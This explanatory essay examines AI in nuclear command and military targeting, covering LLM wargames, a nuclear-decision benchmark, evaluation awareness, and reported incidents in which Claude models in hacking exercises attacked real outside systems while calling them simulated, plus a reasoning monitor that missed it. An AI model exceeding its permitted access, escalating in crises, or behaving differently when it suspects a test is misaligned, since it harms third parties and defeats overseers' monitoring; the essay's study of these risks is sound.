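Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify and fire at targets with very little human help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the system classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats and paid little attention to false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

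That trust was dangerous because nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while the Patriots faced only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so even a rare classification error was likely to kill somebody eventually. A nuclear warning system has a similar problem in peacetime.

The crews' trust was only part of the cause. The Tornado gave no signal identifying it as friendly, and a crew that waited might have been killed if the missile had been real. Officers judging a nuclear warning have more sensors and more colleagues to consult, but they too may believe that waiting could be fatal. A human veto is weak protection when the person holding it has a minute to decide and only the machine's description of the target.

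The Minab school strike of 28 February 2026 involved many more people and is still in dispute. It took place during the American and Israeli war against Iran and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Agahi. The US military was using AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Newsweek reported that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or more than one every minute and a half. Press reports citing American officials attributed the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which supplies Maven's software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief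 executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Palantir and the officials could both be right. Software that works as designed can pick out the wrong building if its data are old. The person who approves the strike can catch the error only if they have enough time and another source of information. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, Minab is weak evidence of automation bias, because nobody outside the inquiry knows what the approving officers saw or how carefully they checked it.

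A nuclear launch would get far more attention than one target among a thousand. The more realistic danger is that, in a war between nuclear powers, a conventional strike based on a similar mistake could hit a nuclear command post or kill a leader, and the other side might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

### Which uses do the arguments support?

Mineiro's opponent at the 2025 debate was Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had led a Pentagon group on autonomous weapons. He asked what data anyone could use to train an AI for nuclear war, since no two nuclear powers had ever fought one. He said AI was "terrible at adapting to novelty" and feared that a system would perform well in peacetime, win its users' trust and then fail in the first real crisis.

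Models have become much more flexible since January 2025, so that last remark now sounds dated. His point about data still holds, because nobody can check even the most capable model's judgement against a set of past nuclear wars, but it applies much more to some uses than to others. Militaries have recorded a great many missile launches, in tests and in wars, so engineers can measure how well a program recognises a launch, but not how well it judges whether that launch is the start of a nuclear attack. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which depends on the political situation.

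| Use of AI | Real cases to test it on | Can a person check the result in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Many | Yes |
| Spotting a faulty sensor | Some | Often, by comparing other sensors |
| Recognising a missile launch | Many | Partly, once radars can see it |
| Judging whether a nuclear attack has begun | None | Hardly |
| Predicting how an enemy would answer a strike | Very few | No |

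The case for AI is strongest in the first three rows. Even Shanahan, who thinks the overall risks of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits, expects AI to add clear value in weapon safety and warhead design. Agahi suggests using AI to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and to look for odd patterns in the data that point to broken equipment. Such software might have caught the faulty chip that produced nonsensical numbers in June 1980.

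Removing false alarms is also safer than raising new ones. If a filter wrongly discarded one real attack in ten, an attacker would still face 90 per cent of the previous chance of retaliation, which in the two-move game is usually far more than enough to deter. A program that wrongly reported an attack, however, could help start a war. Filtering loses this advantage if an enemy learns to fool the filter every time, because that enemy might expect no retaliation.

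A better filter could make officers trust alarms too much. If AI cut false alarms by 90% in the earlier example of a quiet night, an alarm would still be about ten times more likely to be false than true. Officers who rarely saw an alarm might find that hard to believe.

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, defends a use from the bottom row of the table. He works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and wants models of Chinese leaders and forces to help commanders predict how China would react to American strikes. His hypothetical forecast for a conventional attack on a naval base on Hainan island is a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat such forecasts as one input among several,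 and humans would choose the targets.

Planners already have to guess at enemy reactions, and Peters is right that refusing to use a better method would be irresponsible. But it is hard to find out whether the method is better. His example implies a 12 per cent chance of a nuclear reply. Twenty similar crises would all pass without a nuclear reply about 8 per cent of the time if that figure were right, and about 36 per cent of the time if the true chance were only 5 per cent. There have been roughly twenty nuclear crises in history, and few of them resembled an attack on Hainan, so planners could not reliably use the record to tell a good forecast from a bad one. A commander might also mistake the precise percentages for measurements of the risk.

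Planners could still use a model in peacetime to look for enemy reactions they had missed. They would have weeks to argue about its suggestions and would not need to believe its percentages. The workshop participants were also less worried about AI results that people could check without time pressure. But Peters's examples take place during a war, when checking would be hardest.

AI could also move the human decision to before any missile is launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, describes growing use of AI in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop enemy missiles before they fly, through sabotage, cyberattack or air strikes. The software would help predict a launch and find the weapons. Even if a person approved every strike, they could be relying on a forecast that no radar could confirm.

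Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find submarines and mobile launchers, the states that own them might lose confidence that their forces would survive a first strike, and be tempted to use them early. This danger grows as the software becomes more accurate, so better testing and more careful operators would not remove it.

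## Do AI models press the button in simulations, and does it matter what they believe?

An AI model that advises a commander could encourage escalation even if it cannot launch anything itself. In Tao's experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ordered strikes in the final crisis only after another AI had told them an attack was likely. Researchers have since had newer models play national leaders in much longer simulated crises.

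### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three large language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write text of their own, were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

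The two invented states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including how far the opponent's words had matched its actions. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intention in public and chose an action in private, and the two didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

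The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from one by Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, and eleven ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The other ten were nuclear, from an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne attached to them. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, in which the program replaced it with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

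Each model played 14 games, counting its game against itself twice, once for each side. The table shows the share of those games in which the model reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86 per cent | 79 per cent | 64 per cent |
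| Threat against cities or higher | 64 per cent | 29 per cent | 36 per cent |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 per cent | 7 per cent | 14 per cent |

Accounts of the study differ on what happened in "95 per cent" of the games because the paper gives that figure for two results. Both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 20 of the 21. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports the first result in its headline and quotes Payne on the second.

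The figure for nuclear use is probably slightly too high because it includes every action above limited use on the ladder, and two of those are only threats against cities. Three times, a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

All-out war was rare, and two of the three cases were accidents in which GPT-5.2 had picked a lower option and the program raised it to all-out war. In the third case, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war on the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according to intelligence reports, the enemy was about to strike first.

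Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more common than it was, because the two sides made about 31 choices between them in an average game and so had many chances to use nuclear weapons. The paper lists 28 turns on which a model chose limited nuclear use or something higher and the game then continued. Even if every player had also done so on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of roughly 650 choices, or 11 per cent.

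### Deadlines and the missing retreat

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had an announced deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in one game out of six and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Claude's wins fell from six out of six without a deadline to two out of six with one.

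In one deadline game, the two states competed for rare minerals, and whoever held more territory on turn 15 would get all the mining rights. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then fired a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

The deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, as Payne acknowledges. In one, the leader was told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another that the enemy planned to overthrow the government. Either might have led to nuclear use without a deadline. The mineral scenario is better evidence of the deadline's own effect, because GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in both of its games there even though the country's survival was not at stake.

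GPT-5.2 surprised opponents that had learned to expect restraint from it. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's pattern of weak follow-through shortly before a devastating attack by GPT-5.2. A safety tester who had seen only the open-ended games could easily have made the same mistake, so Payne recommends testing models with and without deadlines.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, though losing models sometimes became less violent. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

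The game's rules explain much of this behaviour, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming". On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung of the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a five-point lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count against the winner. The scenarios also included warnings that leaders who backed down would lose allies or invite new challenges. In one game, GPT-5.2 accurately described territory as "the only victory metric". A person who wanted to win under these rules would also have had little reason to make concessions.

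The scoring can't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 also held back in the open-ended games while it was losing. In those games it wrote about containing nuclear risks, although the scoring didn't reward this. But the tournament is weak evidence about whether a model would make concessions in a crisis where doing so would save lives that counted.

The same goes for the finding that nuclear weapons rarely made an opponent back down. After a nuclear strike or a threat against cities, the other side reduced its level of violence 14 or 18 per cent of the time (both figures appear in the paper). In the two-move game, an attacker holds back because it would lose far more from retaliation than it could gain by attacking, but in Payne's game, a side that answered a nuclear strike with restraint lost territory as a result.

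### What such games can show

Payne's own claims are more modest than the headlines. In *Shall we play a game?*, an essay for the university's website, Payne (2026) wrote, "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT." He thinks the results matter because models are starting to support human strategists, and deception and sudden changes of behaviour would matter in any serious use of AI. He concedes in the paper that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the three he tested, as they since have.

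Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's behaviour comes from its training. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and raters tend to prefer peaceful answers. This may have given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for nuclear use rather than an absolute bar, so that a deadline could lead it to use nuclear weapons, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation.

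In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, and Andrew Reddie, who designs wargames, object mainly to how others have interpreted the study. They argue that wargames are a way of studying human judgement, and that their value lies in the experience and fears players bring and in what players say afterwards about their choices. A game between language models has no human players, so it produces data about language models.

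That is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do. It is a much weaker objection to using them to study what a model might advise, and Panda and Reddie accept that researchers can learn something about this from such games.

Panda and Reddie also think the escalation was predictable. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, and the classic works are about threats, resolve and commitment. Far less has been written about how to end a limited nuclear war or accept a defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They keep their doubts for private meetings that are absent from the training data. Panda and Reddie suggest, half joking, that strategists should write more about de-escalation so that future models can learn from it.

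This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because all three models presumably learned from much the same strategic classics and yet behaved very differently. Panda and Reddie also attribute to Payne the idea that human feedback makes models escalate, but he suggested that the feedback restrained GPT-5.2.

Simulations by Leo Keay, a researcher who builds on the King's work, had a calmer outcome. Keay supplied a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, then ran it hundreds of times through wars set in the 2030s, including one over Taiwan. According to RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, nuclear use usually stayed limited and tended to begin when a state was about to lose a conventional war, which resembles GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline. But Keay required the model to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly, which may have produced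 some of the restraint. The article also gives no rates.

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have behaved better. In an older study, from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same crisis between the United States and China to language models and to national security experts. As Payne summarises it, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers easily when the scenario changed. They also took little account of what kind of opponent they faced. The game had no nuclear options, and the models tested are now several generations old, so the study is more useful as a design to repeat than as a guide to current systems.

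### Asking the same question five times

Another kind of test has no opponent and no score. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one of a few fixed options. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at the AI company Scale AI. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

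Half of the scenarios were about escalation in a crisis. The options were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose both nuclear use and no escalation more often than any other model.

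The other scenarios covered building nuclear weapons, stopping other countries from building them, and arms control. The models advised against acquiring nuclear weapons at least 99 per cent of the time. But models that were cautious in one area were not always cautious in another. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, yet it rejected arms control agreements more often than most models did.

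The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek's model did this on 42 per cent. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice.

The country a model was advising affected its recommendations more than the added sentences did. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in policy, because some states openly threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Adding both a statement that the country's survival was in danger and a mention of a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8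 percentage points.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which reached the level of nuclear use in 64 per cent of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its benchmark answers. These figures are closer than they look, since the first is per game and the second per answer. If each of the 31 choices in an average game carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. Choices in a real crisis are not independent, but a low rate per answer is less reassuring if commanders consult the model repeatedly.

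The benchmark has no human answers for comparison. Its answer options also omit many things a real adviser might suggest, such as consulting allies or waiting for better information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

### When a model recognises a test

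The models in these studies had many clues that nobody would die. Payne's states were called Alpha and Beta and fought over a numerical territory score, and the benchmark was a multiple-choice quiz. In this respect the models were like the players in a human wargame, who know they are playing a game.

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition, correct or not, that it is in a test. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats it as a growing obstacle to judging models for military use. In some safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, did so less than 10 per cent of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often.

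Sonnet 4.5 is also the model that never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, while Sonnet 4 escalated to nuclear use in 86 per cent of Payne's games. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that the newer model was more cautious because it believed it was being tested.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and never recommends a nuclear strike in those, but recommends one in 10 per cent of the crises it takes for real. Testers will measure a strike rate of 2 per cent, a fifth of the rate they care about. Now suppose the model recommends strikes in 10 per cent of the cases it takes for a game, because nothing is at stake, and never in crises it takes for real. Testers will measure 8 per cent, although the true rate is zero. They can't tell from the test results alone which kind of model they have.

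UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly advises caution about its own tests for sabotage by AI models, because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover only some kinds of misconduct. CNAS wants the government to build test environments that closely copy real military systems. Testing a model in one would be like running a launch exercise without telling the crew it is an exercise. CNAS also points out that researchers have hardly studied whether a military setting changes how models behave.

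### Real targets in a supposed simulation

In the film *WarGames*, missile crews think a drill is real. Several Claude models said they made the opposite mistake in 2026, mistaking something real for a drill.

The models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises where they had to break into an invented company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In four incidents, models got into the systems of real outside organisations. The most serious involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all apparently belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked a password, which the model used to enter a real company's database.

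Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found the fourth. It first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

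The investigators could return the model to any moment of the incident, change what it saw and run it again, which is impossible with a human suspect. They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and those copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its steps. It could recognise the signs, but it kept explaining them away during the task. When security scanners installed its package, for example, it described them as scripted characters in the exercise.

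The investigators then strengthened the signs that the systems were real. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it now wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before.

A plain statement worked better. When one line of computer output explicitly identified the system as a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminding it which systems it was allowed to touch also helped, but the effect faded. It stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more steps since.

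Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It attacked less often when the investigators added signs that the exercise did not permit it. An unreleased research model worked out that its surroundings were real and stopped at once, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

A separate incident involving Mythos 5 occurred at the UK AI Security Institute in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes the institute's technical report, which records 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet in 122 attempts. The attacks failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

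Anthropic also recreated the malicious-package incident, this time as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. Since that was true this time, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a real case.

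These were hacking exercises, and the models ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards. In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would misbehave in a nuclear command post, but much better evidence that "it thought it was a simulation" is a weak excuse, because the model's statements about what was real sometimes had little connection with what it did.

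### How far are models like launch crews?

The models in Payne's games and in the benchmark played leaders or their advisers, who choose whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither study tested the decision a launch crew faces, which is whether to carry out someone else's order. The hacking exercises come closer to that decision, because the models had been assigned a task and had growing evidence that something was wrong.

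Believing that a situation isn't real makes it easier for both launch officers and AI models to comply. An officer who takes a launch order for a drill has no stated reason to stop, and neither does a model that describes its surroundings as a simulation. Habit may also make compliance easier. The Air Force drills its crews until their actions are automatic, and Mythos 5 became harder to stop with every step it took after a reminder.

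Punishing honesty is risky with both people and models. After what happened to Major Hering, a trainee with doubts had good reason to keep them to himself. CNAS warns that training a model not to write down bad intentions may only teach it to leave them out of its reasoning, without removing them. If the government rejects models because their written reasoning looks suspicious, it will encourage developers to train them this way.

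The two-person rule doesn't help if one officer convinces the other, and an AI monitor can fail in the same way. Anthropic tested a new program that reads models' reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. The British case was more encouraging. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, a smaller model summarising Mythos 5's reasoning at one point refused to continue, and wrote that it would not help with such plans. But it had no power to stop anything, and it soon went back to summarising.

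Models are less like people in their motives. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models may lack anything like it. They may also lack the grief and anger that could drive a president to retaliate after an attack. So even if models were more willing than people to use nuclear weapons first, they might be less willing to retaliate. Payne's tournament can't settle this, because its rules rewarded a model for hitting back whatever its motives.

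Copies of one model are also less independent than the crews in a squadron, whose officers have a lot in common but are still different people. If five copies of a model voted on a launch, a flaw in that model would affect all five votes. The benchmark shows that copies often disagree, but some of that disagreement is closer to random variation than to independent judgment.

Models differ most from people in how they can be tested. The Air Force could hardly run thousands of secret drills on its crews, but a laboratory can run a model 3,000 times in an afternoon, without frightening anybody, and change one sentence at a time to see what makes a difference. This solves the problem of small samples, but researchers must still consider what the model believes. If it recognised the test in all 3,000 runs, they would learn little about what it would do when it didn't recognise one.

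## What have governments promised, and what would make human control real?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons, however AI is used elsewhere, but they have not all promised the same thing.

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Under that wording, AI could still detect an attack, judge how serious it was and draft the response, as long as a person made the final choice.

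The United States, Britain and France had gone further in August 2022, promising human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The Trump administration repeated most of this in May 2026, promising to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions, but it left out the words "all actions critical to". The omission may not matter, but having one human analyst at any point in the process would arguably satisfy the new wording.

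Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 states Congress's policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The quoted words do not mention the information the president receives.

The table follows *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for arms control.

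| Who | When | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | Its nuclear weapons, through "human political control" |
| United States, Britain, France | August 2022 | Every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use |
| United States, China | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US Congress, section 1638 | Fiscal 2025 | The carrying out of the president's decision |
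| China | November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems", with people taking ultimate responsibility |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| United States | May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
| Russia | 2026 | The "field of nuclear weapons", where human judgement plays a decisive role |

Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports human control over decisions on nuclear use. It also endorsed a 2024 summit document with the broader wording on informing and executing those decisions. The fact sheet lists no statement by Israel or North Korea.

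### Votes and a failed conference

Most of these governments have been much less willing to put the promise into an international text. The UN General Assembly's resolution of 1 December, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight over all of NC3, including any parts that use AI, and urged nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure this.

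The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

The British and French votes look odd, because the preamble cites their own promise. Britain and France may have disliked the request to publish how they keep control, or the statement that only the elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them. The United States said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it could lead to "a global governance regime" for a critical technology. It had supported a similar text a year earlier (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use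 of AI*). General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, but this one put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

The next chance came at the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which ended on 22 May 2026. An early draft of its final document called for human control of nuclear weapons "at all times" and for steps to reduce the risks of AI. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, compared the drafts and found that the 21 May version had replaced both with a general reference to discussing "emerging technologies".

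Even that version failed. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. AI did not cause the failure, and adopting the draft would not have produced a promise about AI. The more important loss was probably a requirement that each of the five nuclear states in the treaty answer questions in person about its national report. Other governments could have used those sessions to ask what "human in the loop" meant. The next review conference is in 2031.

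On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

### What the promises leave open

Governments have not agreed on what human control means. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that one state might take it to mean a human in the loop and another a human on the loop. States even define "NC3" differently. In China the term refers mainly to software for command and control, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and decision-making. Russia has listed several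 ways for people to control weapons that use AI, but it opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them.

A government could adopt the automatic launch system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed and say it had kept the decision under human control, because the president would have chosen the responses, perhaps months earlier. If crews still had to turn their keys, the system might even satisfy section 1638.

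A state also has no way to check another's promise. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether a program has permission to send a launch order. An inspector who watched officers authorise a simulated launch still wouldn't know whether anything else could launch without them. A full inspection of the software might settle the matter until somebody changed the code, but it would also show a rival where to attack the system. Few governments should want to offer such an inspection, because players in Schneider's wargames who had a way into the enemy's NC3 became overconfident.

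For automatic launch, the lack of verification may matter less than it seems. A state that automates its threats to frighten its enemies has to tell them, so cheating in secret would defeat the purpose unless the state wants to reassure itself, as the Soviet Union reportedly did with Perimeter. But AI that helps commanders interpret warnings is just as useful when nobody else knows about it. The broad promise of 2022 is therefore harder to verify than the narrow one, and a government would have more to gain by secretly breaking it.

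No rule limits how far AI may shape what the person sees. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of running the country's nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This use of AI does not break the promise to involve people in informing the president, because people presumably read the results. But the promise is a weak safeguard, because it allows routine approval as well as careful checking.

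Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to the very promise of human control. They told Su and colleagues' institute in private that it might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. When the United States sought other countries' support for a declaration on military AI in 2023, it dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons after similar objections.

### Barring AI from named functions

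The most direct proposal is to list the tasks that AI may not perform. The list is meant to prevent both a machine that launches by itself and the gradual spread of software from harmless jobs into dangerous ones. A roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) supported clear limits on launch-related functions, but would still allow AI to be used for maintenance, monitoring and finding security flaws. Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to deny funding for using an autonomous system to launch a nuclear weapon. That would be firmer than section 1638, because officials can't lawfully spend money Congress has forbidden them to spend.

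Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, also wants nuclear states to discuss automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks face the always/never dilemma, because one that blocks the wrong message could stop an authorised launch, and an enemy might try to trigger it.

A ban on automatic launch would slow a launch only slightly. On Blair's schedule, people take about five minutes to give, send and carry out the order, and a machine could save only part of that. A ban could make retaliation less certain, because an attack might kill everyone who can give the order. A state can reduce that risk by stationing officers in protected bunkers, as the Soviet Union did. Lowther and McGiffin would object that this is too slow or too uncertain. Banning AI from advising commanders would meet much wider resistance, because the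 Pentagon already wants to use AI this way.

AI companies could set their own limits, as the roundtable suggested, but they may not be able to enforce them. When Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that its models would not run autonomous weapons, the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was asking a full appeals court to rehear its challenge.

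### Keeping sources of warning independent

Officers could dismiss the false alarm of November 1979 because some sensor data bypassed NORAD's computers. Keeping a separate channel like this would protect against a single program corrupting all the warning data that officers see.

Suppose that satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will give one on the same night about once in a million nights. Suppose instead that a single program combines their data, and on one night in 10,000 it wrongly shows an attack on both. False alarms that seem to have two sources are then about 100 times more common, even if the program is more accurate than either sensor.

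Requiring both sources would cost money and delay the decision, since officers would have to wait for the radars. It would also make a real attack easier to miss. If each source detects 95 per cent of attacks, both will detect about 90 per cent. That would usually still be enough to deter an attack.

Nobody seems to oppose independent warning in principle. The resistance comes from the fear of missing a stealthy attack, a fear that Su and colleagues think could push states towards wider and faster use of AI. NORAD's Pathfinder and similar projects were also meant to bring separate sources together. They need not remove the separate feeds, but an officer with one clear display may stop checking those feeds, and a budget office may question paying for them.

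### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, regular check for ways nuclear weapons might go off or be launched by accident, by mistake or without permission. The United States conducted one in 2022. Isabelle Williams argued in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) that every nuclear state now needs reviews that take account of AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately, but neither assumption is safe with AI.

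A review is the best remedy for Shanahan's worry that a chatbot's summary could reach the president unnoticed. Reviewers could trace a briefing back to its sources and find any software used to produce it. They would do this in peacetime, so it would take no time in a crisis and would not weaken retaliation.

Reviewers would have to see some of a government's best-kept secrets, though, and few people understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI. The reviewers' findings would also go out of date quickly if the software changed every few months. Kimball wants independent audits and regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, which would help keep the findings current. The votes on the UN resolution suggest that governments would resist the reports more than the reviews, because a state can review its own forces without telling anyone the results.

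### Testing the human and the machine together

Engineers can measure how often a program is wrong by testing it alone, but a commander needs to know how often the program and its operators are wrong together. Suppose a program wrongly reports an attack in 20 of 1,000 drills. Officers who check it carefully catch 18 of the mistakes. Officers who have come to trust it catch ten, so ten false reports get through instead of two, even though the program's error rate is the same.

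*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a June 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and staging cyberattacks on the software while they use it. The tests are meant to counter automation bias and enemies who exploit it. Testing would delay new software but would not slow a launch.

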